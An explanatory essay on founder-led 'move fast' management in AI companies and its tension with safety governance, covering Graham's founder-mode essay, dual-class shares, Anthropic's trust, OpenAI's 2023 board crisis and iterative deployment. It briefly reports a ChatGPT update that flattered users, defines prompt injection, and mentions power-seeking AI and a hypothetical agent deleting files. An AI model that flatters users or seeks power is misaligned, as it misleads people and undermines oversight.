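# Founder-led "move fast" management in AI companies and its tension with metric-based governance

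## Founder mode, taste and metrics

Founder mode is a way of running a large company in which the founder stays directly involved at every level instead of leading through layers of managers. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, named it in September 2024. Founders still run several leading AI companies, including OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). These companies also publish policies that tie a model's release to its safety test results, so someone has to decide which to follow when a founder's judgement conflicts with those results.

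### Graham's essay

*Founder Mode* (Graham, 2024) starts with a talk that Brian Chesky, co-founder and chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb, gave at a Y Combinator event. As Airbnb grew, well-meaning people gave Chesky advice on running it that Graham summarizes as "hire good people and give them room to do their jobs." Chesky followed it, with results that Graham calls disastrous, and then developed another approach, partly by studying how Steve Jobs ran Apple. Many founders in the audience told Graham similar stories.

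Graham's explanation is that the advice describes how to run a company you didn't found, and he thinks founders can do things that hired managers can't. He calls the usual approach manager mode and compares it to modular design, in which an engineer treats each component as a black box. The chief executive tells direct reports what to do and lets them decide how, since getting involved in the details counts as micromanaging. Graham argues that this lets bad managers go unnoticed. In practice, he writes, the advice often means hiring "professional fakers" who then ruin the company. He also writes that senior executives, as a class, include some of the world's most skilful liars, though he softens this in a footnote to skill at "managing up", or handling one's own boss.

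A chief executive who hears about the company only from direct reports knows only what they choose to pass on, and they have an interest in how it sounds. Chesky had made this point without the insults in a 2023 interview, saying that a leader who stays out of the details cannot tell whether the people he hired are doing a good job.

Graham admits that it is much less clear what founder mode consists of. He is fairly sure that chief executives will stop dealing with the company only through their direct reports, and that "skip-level" meetings, with people two or more levels down, will become normal, but beyond that he is guessing. Jobs used to hold an annual retreat for the 100 people he considered most important at Apple, who were not the 100 highest on the organisation chart. Graham had never heard of another company doing this, and he doesn't know whether others should. "That's how little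 we know about founder mode," he writes. He knew of no books on the subject.

The evidence is thin in other ways too, and it rests mainly on Airbnb's recovery. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Amplify the Advantages of Working at a Founder-Led Company*, bookings fell by 80% when the pandemic struck in early 2020. Chesky laid off a quarter of the staff, reorganised the business divisions into functional teams and put all product planning on a single road map. Revenue reached almost $6 billion in 2021 and almost $10 billion in 2023. But travel also recovered in those years, which would have helped any rental company, and we can't know how Airbnb would have done if Chesky had delegated. Graham also describes the founders who agreed with Chesky as among the most successful that Y Combinator had funded, so they presumably didn't include founders who kept hold of every detail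 and went bankrupt. Colvin (2024), in *Is ‘founder mode’ or ‘manager mode’ better?*, warns of the same survivor bias in the returns of very large founder-run companies.

In his last footnote, Graham predicts that people will misuse founder mode. Founders who can't delegate even what they should will use it as an excuse, and managers who aren't founders will try to act like founders. He concedes that the results will be messy when this goes wrong, because the modular approach "does at least limit the damage a bad CEO can do." That protection comes from the same black boxes that hide bad managers from a good chief executive.

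### Whether the choice is a false one

The strongest objection came from Tristan Handy, founder of the software company dbt Labs, who agrees with much of what Graham says. Like Graham, he favors going directly to the person who knows, because information gets distorted as it moves through a hierarchy. But in *‘Founder mode’ is missing a key to growth*, Handy (2024) calls the two modes a "false binary". He argues that experienced executives know how to build a global sales force or get hundreds of engineers to produce one consistent product, which almost no founders have had the chance to learn. He also rejects the claim that managing up is lying, since someone who works hard to persuade the boss of a hard-won view is doing their job. He suggests that founders who feel deceived by their executives consider their own role in hiring them.

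Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management reaches a similar conclusion from examples. In Chief Executive's *‘Founder Mode’ Reality Check*, he grants that Graham has a point. After a professional manager faltered at the computer company Michael Dell had founded, Dell returned and successfully rebuilt it. Sonnenfeld also lists founders who struggled, including Travis Kalanick at Uber and Andrew Mason at Groupon. The share price of the restaurant chain Chipotle rose more than tenfold under Brian Niccol, a hired manager who took over after the founder left. Sonnenfeld argues that a leader's style has to change as the business ages and that no single mode suits every company. These examples show that neither mode is safe by itself, but they can't show which works better on average.

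Graham's text partly supports his critics. He accepts that nobody can run a company of 2,000 people as they ran it with 20, and expects the limits of each manager's autonomy to shift as that manager earns trust. Chesky's practice seems to have moved the same way. *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says AI writes 60% of its code* (Glodek, 2026) reports that by August 2026 he was telling leaders to start in the details, build up trust "and then let go." Described like that, founder mode differs from conventional management mostly in degree, except that the founder keeps the right to step back in at any level, at any time, and decide. Graham says almost nothing about the basis on which the founder should decide.

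### Move fast and break things

The attachment to speed is older than the essay. Its best-known slogan, "Move fast and break things," comes from Facebook, now Meta. In *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO*, Zuckerberg (2012) quoted it to future investors on 1 February 2012 as something Facebook staff already said. The letter was part of Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. A few months later, Fortune (2012) described posters with almost the same words all over the company's campus, next to others that read "Done is better than perfect".

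Zuckerberg wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they come to fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. He argued that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." He called the wider approach the Hacker Way, in which engineers release small changes quickly, learn from what happens and fix them, rather than trying to get everything right at once.

Moving fast works when mistakes do little harm, someone notices them soon and an engineer can undo them. A broken feature on a website usually meets those conditions. Zuckerberg told staff to make bold decisions even if that meant being wrong some of the time, but he did not address errors that nobody can undo.

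Facebook's original version of "move fast" relied on data at least as much as on instinct, which people who quote the slogan tend to leave out. Zuckerberg wrote that, to support quick releases, Facebook had built a testing framework that could try out "thousands of versions of Facebook" at any given time. Another office saying, "Code wins arguments", meant that engineers should build a prototype and see whether it worked instead of debating for days, and that the best idea should win over the view of whoever managed the most people. Practice may not always have matched this description, since Zuckerberg was writing to potential investors.

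### Taste and two kinds of metric

In technology, "taste" means trained personal judgement about whether something is good, made without a stated measure. An editor uses taste when they can tell that a chapter fails before they can explain why. Taste comes from long practice and can be excellent. MIT Sloan Management Review lists something close to it among the advantages founders have over hired managers: deep, intuitive knowledge of their field, "hard to quantify", that leads them to unorthodox decisions with outsize returns. But taste is hard to oversee, because an outsider can't check the reasoning or tell in advance what result would change the judge's mind.

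AI companies use taste to judge their own models. Before each launch, OpenAI has internal experts spend significant time with the new model to get a feel for how it behaves. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and keeps them because they may catch problems that automated tests miss.

Metric-based governance is oversight in which decisions follow from measurements, under rules fixed before anyone sees the results. A company can measure a great deal without governing itself this way. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, OpenAI could look at hundreds of signals before one release. With that many, a person who chooses which ones count after seeing them all has almost as much freedom as a person with none.

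Product metrics measure whether people like and use a product. Examples are thumbs up or down on an answer, time spent, and how many users return. Companies often collect them through A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Safety metrics measure whether a model could do serious harm. The main ones here are evaluations, which are repeatable tests that score what a model can do or how it behaves. A company compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its published safety policy, called a safety framework, calls for stronger safeguards.

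High scores on product metrics are a reason to release a model, while high scores on tests of dangerous abilities are a reason to delay release or at least strengthen the model's protections first. A single improvement can raise both. If a new model is much better at planning laboratory experiments, biologists will like it and use it more, but it will also be closer to the point where it could help someone make a weapon. Safeguards create the same conflict, because a model that refuses risky requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones and annoy users. Calling a company "data-driven" therefore doesn't show whether it gives priority to product metrics or to safety tests.

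Good product metrics can hide a fault. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in spring 2025, the A/B tests looked good, but some expert testers correctly felt that something was slightly off. The new version flattered its users. Commenting on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers' "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025).

### Who decides, and on what evidence

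People arguing about founder mode often conflate who has the last word with what counts as evidence. Founder mode concerns only who decides, while metric-based governance mainly concerns evidence, though it needs someone with enough authority to enforce the rules. A company can therefore have founder mode, metric-based governance, both or neither.

- **A founder who relies on judgement.** Jobs picked the 100 guests for his retreat himself. As far as Graham reports, he used no formula, and the organisation chart didn't bind him.
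- **A founder who follows measurements.** Zuckerberg's letter describes this arrangement, with a founder in charge and thousands of test versions to settle what works. Chesky has some of it too. Glodek reports that he closely monitors how much AI Airbnb's staff use and what they produce with it, and she presents this as founder mode in action.
- **A committee that relies on impressions.** OpenAI's expert testers are the nearest real case, although in 2025 they could only advise. If a company gave such a panel the final vote on a release, it would have formal sign-off, with minutes and signatures, resting on how the model felt to use.
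- **A committee that follows measurements.** Imagine a board that agrees in January to hold back any model scoring above 50 on a test of help with biological weapons. In June a model scores 53. The board holds it back, even though every member who has tried the model thinks it harmless.

The members in the last example may well be right about the model, in which case the rule has deprived the company of a good product for no benefit. They may also be wrong in a way that no amount of trying the model would have revealed.

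An AI company may rely on weak evidence, its founder may be free to set test results aside, or both may be true. Anyone worried about how the company makes decisions needs to know which problem it has, because replacing the founder with a committee does not improve the evidence, and adding more tests does not restrain a founder who can ignore the results.

### The idea in 2026

Two years after the essay, founder mode has become a standard recommendation for companies adapting to AI. Chesky was already making this case in July 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that big, professionally managed companies "aren't organized" to adapt the way a start-up can. In August 2026 he said that the winners of AI would be companies that embrace transformation, and again recommended founder mode as the way to do so. Earlier that year he told investors that AI had cut the time from concept to launch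 at Airbnb by as much as 60%. If building takes less than half as long, each round of approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time, which may be why the argument for fewer layers of management sounds stronger now than in 2024.

*Why the AI age calls for 'founder mode'* (Shontell, 2026) takes the idea furthest. Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, wrote in October that the era of the "cautious, data-driven technocrat" is giving way to founder mode. She also widens the term to cover any hands-on leader who acts quickly and on conviction, whether or not that person founded anything, and quotes Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, on agility as a "superpower". Graham had listed a similar spread from founders to managers as a misuse.

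Shontell's article introduces a magazine issue and supports the claim with profiles of admired executives, without a comparison group. Most of them lead companies that buy AI or supply its builders, where excessive caution means losing a market. She has business data in mind, and her argument doesn't address whether a laboratory should wait for the result of a weapons test. She was aware of the danger, though. The article opens with a former Anthropic researcher accusing the major laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and with Shontell's trip to San Francisco to ask Altman, among other things, what he would do if he concluded that AI could not be built safely.

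## How founders keep the last word

Founding a company doesn't give anyone a legal right to keep running it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that founders usually sell shares to venture capital firms, which take seats on the board and gain a say in hiring and firing the chief executive. Each funding round then reduces the founder's stake. The paper cites the start-up NetScaler, whose founder ended up with 3% while a single investor held 60%. AI companies raise far more money than most start-ups, so one would expect their founders to have lost control long ago.

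Founders have kept the last word by holding shares with extra votes, influencing who sits on the board, and using their authority as chief executive. They can also rely on staff and investors who would leave with them. That loyalty isn't written into any legal document, but it brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI within five days of the board firing him in November 2023.

### Shares with extra votes

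A company can issue two classes of shares that are worth the same but carry different numbers of votes. Suppose the founder owns 12 million of a company's 100 million shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else owns the other 88 million, with one vote each. The founder then casts 120 million of the 208 million votes, or 58%, while owning 12% of the company, so he wins even if every other shareholder votes against him. At ten votes a share, he keeps his majority as long as he owns more than one eleventh of the company, about 9%.

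The founder's voting majority lets him elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. The directors can still dismiss him, but he can vote them out afterwards. Other shareholders can't outvote him, but they can sell their shares, or sue if he abuses his position. A regulator can step in if the company breaks the law.

Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Elon Musk now controls his AI company, xAI, through the rocket company SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in early 2026. SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June.

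Issuing new shares dilutes a founder's extra votes. If the company in the example sells another 100 million one-vote shares, the founder's 120 million votes fall to 39% of the total, and the other shareholders can outvote him. A founder who has to keep raising money for computing power would reach that point sooner than most.

Investors seem willing to accept these arrangements. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41% of US companies going public had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Selection may explain this gap too, since the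 founders of the most promising companies are probably the ones who can demand extra votes.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company went public. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put Amodei's stake at about 2% in August 2026. The seven co-founders held roughly equal stakes, so together they had about 14% at most. With ordinary shares alone, they would lose any vote on which the other shareholders agreed.

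Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out a new arrangement for the public offering. The company completed the offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Control now rests mainly on two shares, neither of which entitles its holder to any profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one of two shares with special voting rights. This share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, called the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders, including members of the public, split the other 49.9%. Business partners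 such as Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares.

The Class F share avoids the weakness in the earlier example because its 50.1% stays fixed however many new shares Anthropic issues. It also doesn't depend on the founders' wealth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

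Amodei can't cast that vote alone. If no majority of the co-founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The founders lose the Class F votes once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. If the same majority rule applies as people leave, two of the last three founders could direct just over half the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until they lose the Class F votes, and the trust to run it afterwards.

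### How far the trust's power goes

The trust is older than the founders' share. Its lawyers described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

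Their majority on the board is also less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the company's charter as it stood before the offering. The trust had the power to appoint a majority of the board, but one of its four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the chief executive could break a tie.

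The October filing shows two further limits on the trust. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the trust can't fill one of its seats without others' approval. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

Outside shareholders would struggle to defend the trust in court. To enforce its terms, they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and throughout the case. The shares in the offering and the founders' ordinary shares total about 2.8 billion, so a tenth of those alone would have cost more than $20 billion at the offering price. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also sue, but a dissatisfied shareholder may want to challenge two of those three.

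Electing directors also gives only indirect control over decisions about a model. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, management makes most of those decisions. The company explains its reasons for going ahead in a periodic Risk Report.

| Body | Safety decisions it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release should proceed | The board can replace the chief executive |
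| Board | Approval of a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk other companies' AI already poses; general oversight through a safety committee | Management makes the ordinary decisions |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Separate approval of the same Risk Reports | Otherwise acts mainly through the directors it elects |
| Founders' company | None directly; it elects the other directors | Most of the founders have to agree |
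| Ordinary shareholders | None | The founders' share outvotes them |

Amodei needs approval from both the board and the trust to rely heavily on the argument that releasing a risky model adds little danger because competitors have released similar ones. A company under pressure might find that argument tempting. loops adds that the earlier charter required the trust to receive advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

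If the trustees objected to an ordinary release, their main remedy would be to change the directors, who could then overrule or dismiss Amodei. That could easily take longer than the release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such questions. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

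### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board in 2023 had more legal power over its chief executive than Anthropic's trust has now. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit living on donations, and later created for-profit subsidiaries so that it could raise capital and pay staff partly in shares. The nonprofit's board still controlled everything. It had no shareholders who could vote it out and no duty to make a profit. Fan and Nguyen give the sequence of events that November:

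- **17 November.** The board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the only senior manager who had known beforehand, became interim chief executive.
- **18 November.** Investors and employees put pressure on the board, and news reports suggested that it already wanted both men back.
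- **19 November.** The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.
- **20 November.** Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Murati was among the signatories. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them.
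- **21–22 November.** OpenAI announced a deal, and Altman and Brockman returned to their posts. Of the directors who had stayed on after the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman had to give up his own place on the board, but he later got it back.

The employees' letter had no legal force, and the directors could have refused its demands. But if all the signers had left as they threatened, the board would have controlled a company with about 30 employees. That company would also have depended for computing power on Microsoft, which would have employed everyone who had left. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

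The staff had money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, points to a sale of employees' shares that was under way at the time. Investors were pulling out and considering valuing the shares at zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Money may not have been the main motive, though, and the chapter presents its account as speculation. In their letter, employees criticized the board's handling of the dismissal and its competence to oversee the company, and many may simply have believed those criticisms.

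The crisis is also a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because an independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The board had the right to remove a founder but no way to keep the staff and computers that gave the company its value. It might have won if it had explained its decision more clearly in public and secured the support of Microsoft and senior staff beforehand.

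### What OpenAI's nonprofit can block now

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. That stake would not normally give control, but an agreement with California's attorney general preserves the Foundation's right to appoint and remove every director. Altman therefore has no equivalent of the founders' share at Anthropic, and the Foundation can legally replace the board that employs him.

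The agreement also covers individual models. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The committee may therefore act on its judgement when the measurements look fine, but only to stop something. Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

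The committee's independence matters because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

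If the Foundation dismissed Altman, employees could still threaten to leave, as they did when they defeated the old board. Halting one release would be a smaller step and might not provoke the same reaction, so the committee's power to do that is more usable than the power to fire him.

### Do these structures drift towards profit?

Some legal scholars doubt that any such structure can hold. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. If a company spends money to avoid polluting, a bidder can offer its shareholders a higher price, planning to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder may prefer a clean company, but owns too few shares to affect the outcome and so takes the money. Directors who expect such a bid abandon the commitment first to keep control. Drift can also happen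 without a bidder, because many directors believe the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the argument to companies that have already weakened their shareholders. There, it sees a different threat from "superstakeholders": employees and technology suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company can't do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can only sell, but a group of researchers can take their skills to a competitor, and a cloud provider controls the computers the company needs. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders when superstakeholders were the greater threat.

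OpenAI's history fits the prediction fairly well. It moved from donations to investments with capped profits, and then to a public benefit corporation, citing its need for capital. The new legal form may do little to prevent further drift, since courts rarely second-guess how directors balance profit against a public purpose. But the same restructuring gave the nonprofit's safety committee an explicit power to halt releases, so not every change has been in that direction. One company's history also can't show that drift is inevitable.

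The chapter suggests paying employees partly according to safety results, for example by giving them more shares if the company avoids accidents. But it notes that some harms may take decades to appear, long after the shares have paid out. It also notes that because safety is hard to measure, whoever measures it would have great influence over everyone's pay.

Supporters of founder control can reasonably reply that Hart and Zingales themselves list shares with unequal votes, and boards that outsiders can't easily remove, among the ways a founder can protect a social mission. The Information reported that Anthropic planned its founders' share to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholder pressure. A hostile bidder can't buy a majority of the votes while that share exists. If Amodei delays a profitable model for safety reasons, investors who object can sell their shares, but they can't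 replace him.

The value of that protection depends on the founders' own commitment, because it would shield them equally if they decided to take more risk. Their pledges to give away most of their wealth may make personal profit matter less to them, though a higher share price would also give them more to donate. If they did take more risk, the trust could still change most of the board. But if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, its power depends partly on the same employees the chapter considers a source of drift.

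Suppliers' influence is harder to assess, because taking away Amazon's and Google's votes doesn't reduce Anthropic's need for computing power. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of it, against $131 billion in hand. Sharma proposes that, before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and what the company would owe its customers. Anthropic could probably pay for one such delay out of its cash, but a long one would be much harder to fund, whoever held the votes.

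## How speed changes decisions inside the companies

Few decisions in an AI company reach the board, and many never reach the founder. Researchers and engineers choose what to build, and their managers set its staffing and deadline. By the time senior leaders consider a release, the company may already have a launch date, and these earlier choices have determined how much the staff know about the product's faults.

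### From idea to launch at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen describes this process from the inside in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He co-founded the data company Segment before joining OpenAI in May 2024, and published his account in July 2025, three weeks after leaving. While he was there, the staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000.

When French-Owen arrived at OpenAI, he asked about the next quarter's roadmap and learned that there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left. A few people would start building something they believed in without asking permission, and others joined if it looked promising. There was no central planning committee, so the team that intended to do the work usually made the decisions. French-Owen sums this up as "Code wins", which is close to a Facebook saying that Zuckerberg quoted to investors in 2012. He also mentions that a large share of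 OpenAI's engineers came from Meta.

OpenAI developed Codex, its coding agent, this way. A user gives Codex a programming task, and it works alone and returns a proposed change for review. In November 2024 OpenAI set a goal of launching such an agent in 2025. By French-Owen's count, three or four prototypes were circulating inside the company before it decided to push for a launch. It then merged two teams into a group of about 17 people, who finished the product seven weeks after writing the first line of code. When the group needed more experienced engineers to meet the launch date, ChatGPT's managers lent it two the next day. The night before the launch, five members of the group stayed up until 4 a.m. to install the code, then came back for the announcement at 8 a.m. and switched Codex on.

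French-Owen had never seen an organisation of any size go from an idea to a freely available product so quickly. He thinks the loose structure suits research, because people often can't tell in advance which ideas will work, and a company without a fixed plan can change direction when it learns something. He also praises OpenAI for promoting leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. Skill at presentations or office politics mattered less than elsewhere. Senior executives followed the work closely and often joined staff discussions on Slack. This resembles Graham's founder mode, except that the executives left most decisions to the teams.

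The speed caused problems in OpenAI's code. Different teams had written about half a dozen versions of the same basic software tools, the main server program had become "a bit of a dumping ground", and the automated checks on shared code failed more often than French-Owen expected. OpenAI could afford this waste because, by his account, almost every other expense was tiny next to the cost of computing power. The pace was also hard on staff. French-Owen cut short his paternity leave for Codex and worked until 11 or midnight most nights with a newborn at home.

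He also observed that researchers chose their own problems, so a problem that seemed boring or already solved probably wouldn't get any attention. Much of safety testing repeats similar checks on each new model, and a company that relies on researchers' enthusiasm may have to assign that work.

French-Owen found more safety work at OpenAI than the company's critics had led him to expect. Many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection, in which someone hijacks a model by hiding instructions in text it reads. Fewer worked on what he calls theoretical risks, such as an AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. He thought OpenAI should publish much more of its safety work. His account of the Codex launch doesn't mention a safety review, though there may have been one. But if teams start without permission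 and the first formal decision is to launch, a reviewer will probably get involved late, when any objection threatens a date that people have worked weekends to meet.

This is one engineer's view of a company he liked, and he mostly saw how it built products, not how it decided whether a new model was too dangerous to release.

### Spreading a founder's judgement

Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in February 2026, when Amodei said it had become nearly impossible for him to weigh in on every technical and product decision. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how he tries to influence the decisions he doesn't make. He estimates that he spends a third of his working hours, perhaps 40%, on keeping the company's culture healthy. Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on topics ranging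 from product strategy to geopolitics. Staff call this the Dario Vision Quest. He also answers questions in his own Slack channel and tries to hire people he trusts so that he can speak candidly to them.

An engineer who has listened to these talks for a year can often guess what Amodei would want without asking him. This suits a company trying to move fast because engineers can then skip a round of approval.

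Promotion has a similar effect, because people copy the colleagues who get ahead. Ben Kuhn, who works at Anthropic, thinks his most effective colleagues differ from the rest more in finding work that achieves a lot for each hour spent than in technical ability. Anthropic hires only people of very high technical ability, so differences in ability explain less about who does best. Finding such work takes taste as well as agency, which Kuhn defines as initiative and persistence.

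Kuhn describes taste as the quality of a person's predictions, such as what an experiment will find or how easily people will use a tool, which makes it closer to measurement than the word suggests. When he asks one manager for advice, the manager asks him what he thinks will happen. Kuhn recommends making such predictions explicit and going back to them later to find out how good one's taste is. He adds that Anthropic's most senior researchers and managers are the most obsessive about reading hundreds of individual data points by hand, and that they often find severe problems this way.

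He also thinks taste is narrow, so someone may have an excellent sense of how a model's personality should feel and no special insight into anything else. If he is right, a founder can pass on priorities through talks, but not good judgement in a specialist field such as biological weapons, and the founder may lack that judgement too.

Kuhn advises colleagues not to depend on permission, because the best projects often look unpromising to everyone else. They can instead announce what they intend to do and give others a chance to object. He was himself sceptical when teammates wanted to rewrite the software that runs Anthropic's models for users, but the rewrite took about a week and at least doubled the software's efficiency. Under this approach, work goes ahead unless someone with doubts notices the plan and objects in time. The approach seems worth its risks for an internal rewrite, but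 it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a dangerous model, and Kuhn doesn't suggest using it for that.

Amodei uses recruitment to influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name the practice to look like a good cultural fit, which would give other companies a false impression of what attracts people.

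If new staff at Anthropic learn which opinions the founder likes, he could hear them repeated and mistake that for independent agreement. People hired because they share his outlook are also likely to share his blind spots.

Even when leaders speak frankly, employees may disagree with them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. Several employees of leading AI companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

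### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has a serious safety argument for moving quickly through what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches how people use it and corrects what goes wrong. Part of the argument is that a laboratory can't foresee everything people will try. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that two years of real use taught the company things about abuse that it couldn't have learned any other way. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that gradual releases give people, institutions and lawmakers time to adjust. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks.

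OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest version of the argument that releasing AI systems can help make later ones safe. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. A company that expects a jump can prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It concludes that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because if each system resembles the one before, the company can learn how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one.

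One case partly supports this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited group inside the company used it, it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Because the failures appeared during limited internal use, the case is better evidence for monitoring models in use than for releasing them to the public.

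Critics of the argument focus on what counts as enough reason to wait. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to how the company described its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI now presented that decision as the outsized caution of people who expected a sudden jump. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage, who had worked on the release, disagreed. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which is more or less what it now calls iterative deployment. He feared that the new account set up a burden of proof under which the company would act only on overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

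Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and makes small changes each time. Some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones, so lessons from the earlier ones may not apply. OpenAI acknowledges that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

### When a mistake can be undone

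Iterative deployment, like moving fast at Facebook, works only if people notice harm soon and the company can undo it. Two hypothetical cases illustrate how much this matters for AI.

Suppose an update to a coding agent makes it delete the wrong file in one task out of 2,000. The team tries 500 tasks before launch, so it has only a 22% chance of seeing the fault. Users run 100,000 tasks on the first day, and the agent deletes the wrong file in about 50 of them. The affected users notice because their programs stop working, and some complain within hours. Engineers switch the update off, the users restore their files from the saved history of their code, and the team adds a test for the fault. Longer testing would have delayed a useful product and might still have missed the problem, so early release was probably the right choice.

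Suppose a new model can guide someone with a little laboratory training past the steps that used to stop them from growing a dangerous virus. Their questions look similar to a vaccine researcher's, and they have reason to hide their purpose. The laboratory work takes months, so the first weeks after release look the same whether or not the model is dangerous. If the company discovers the problem, it can switch the model off, but the person will still have what they learned. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't switch off the copies other people are running.

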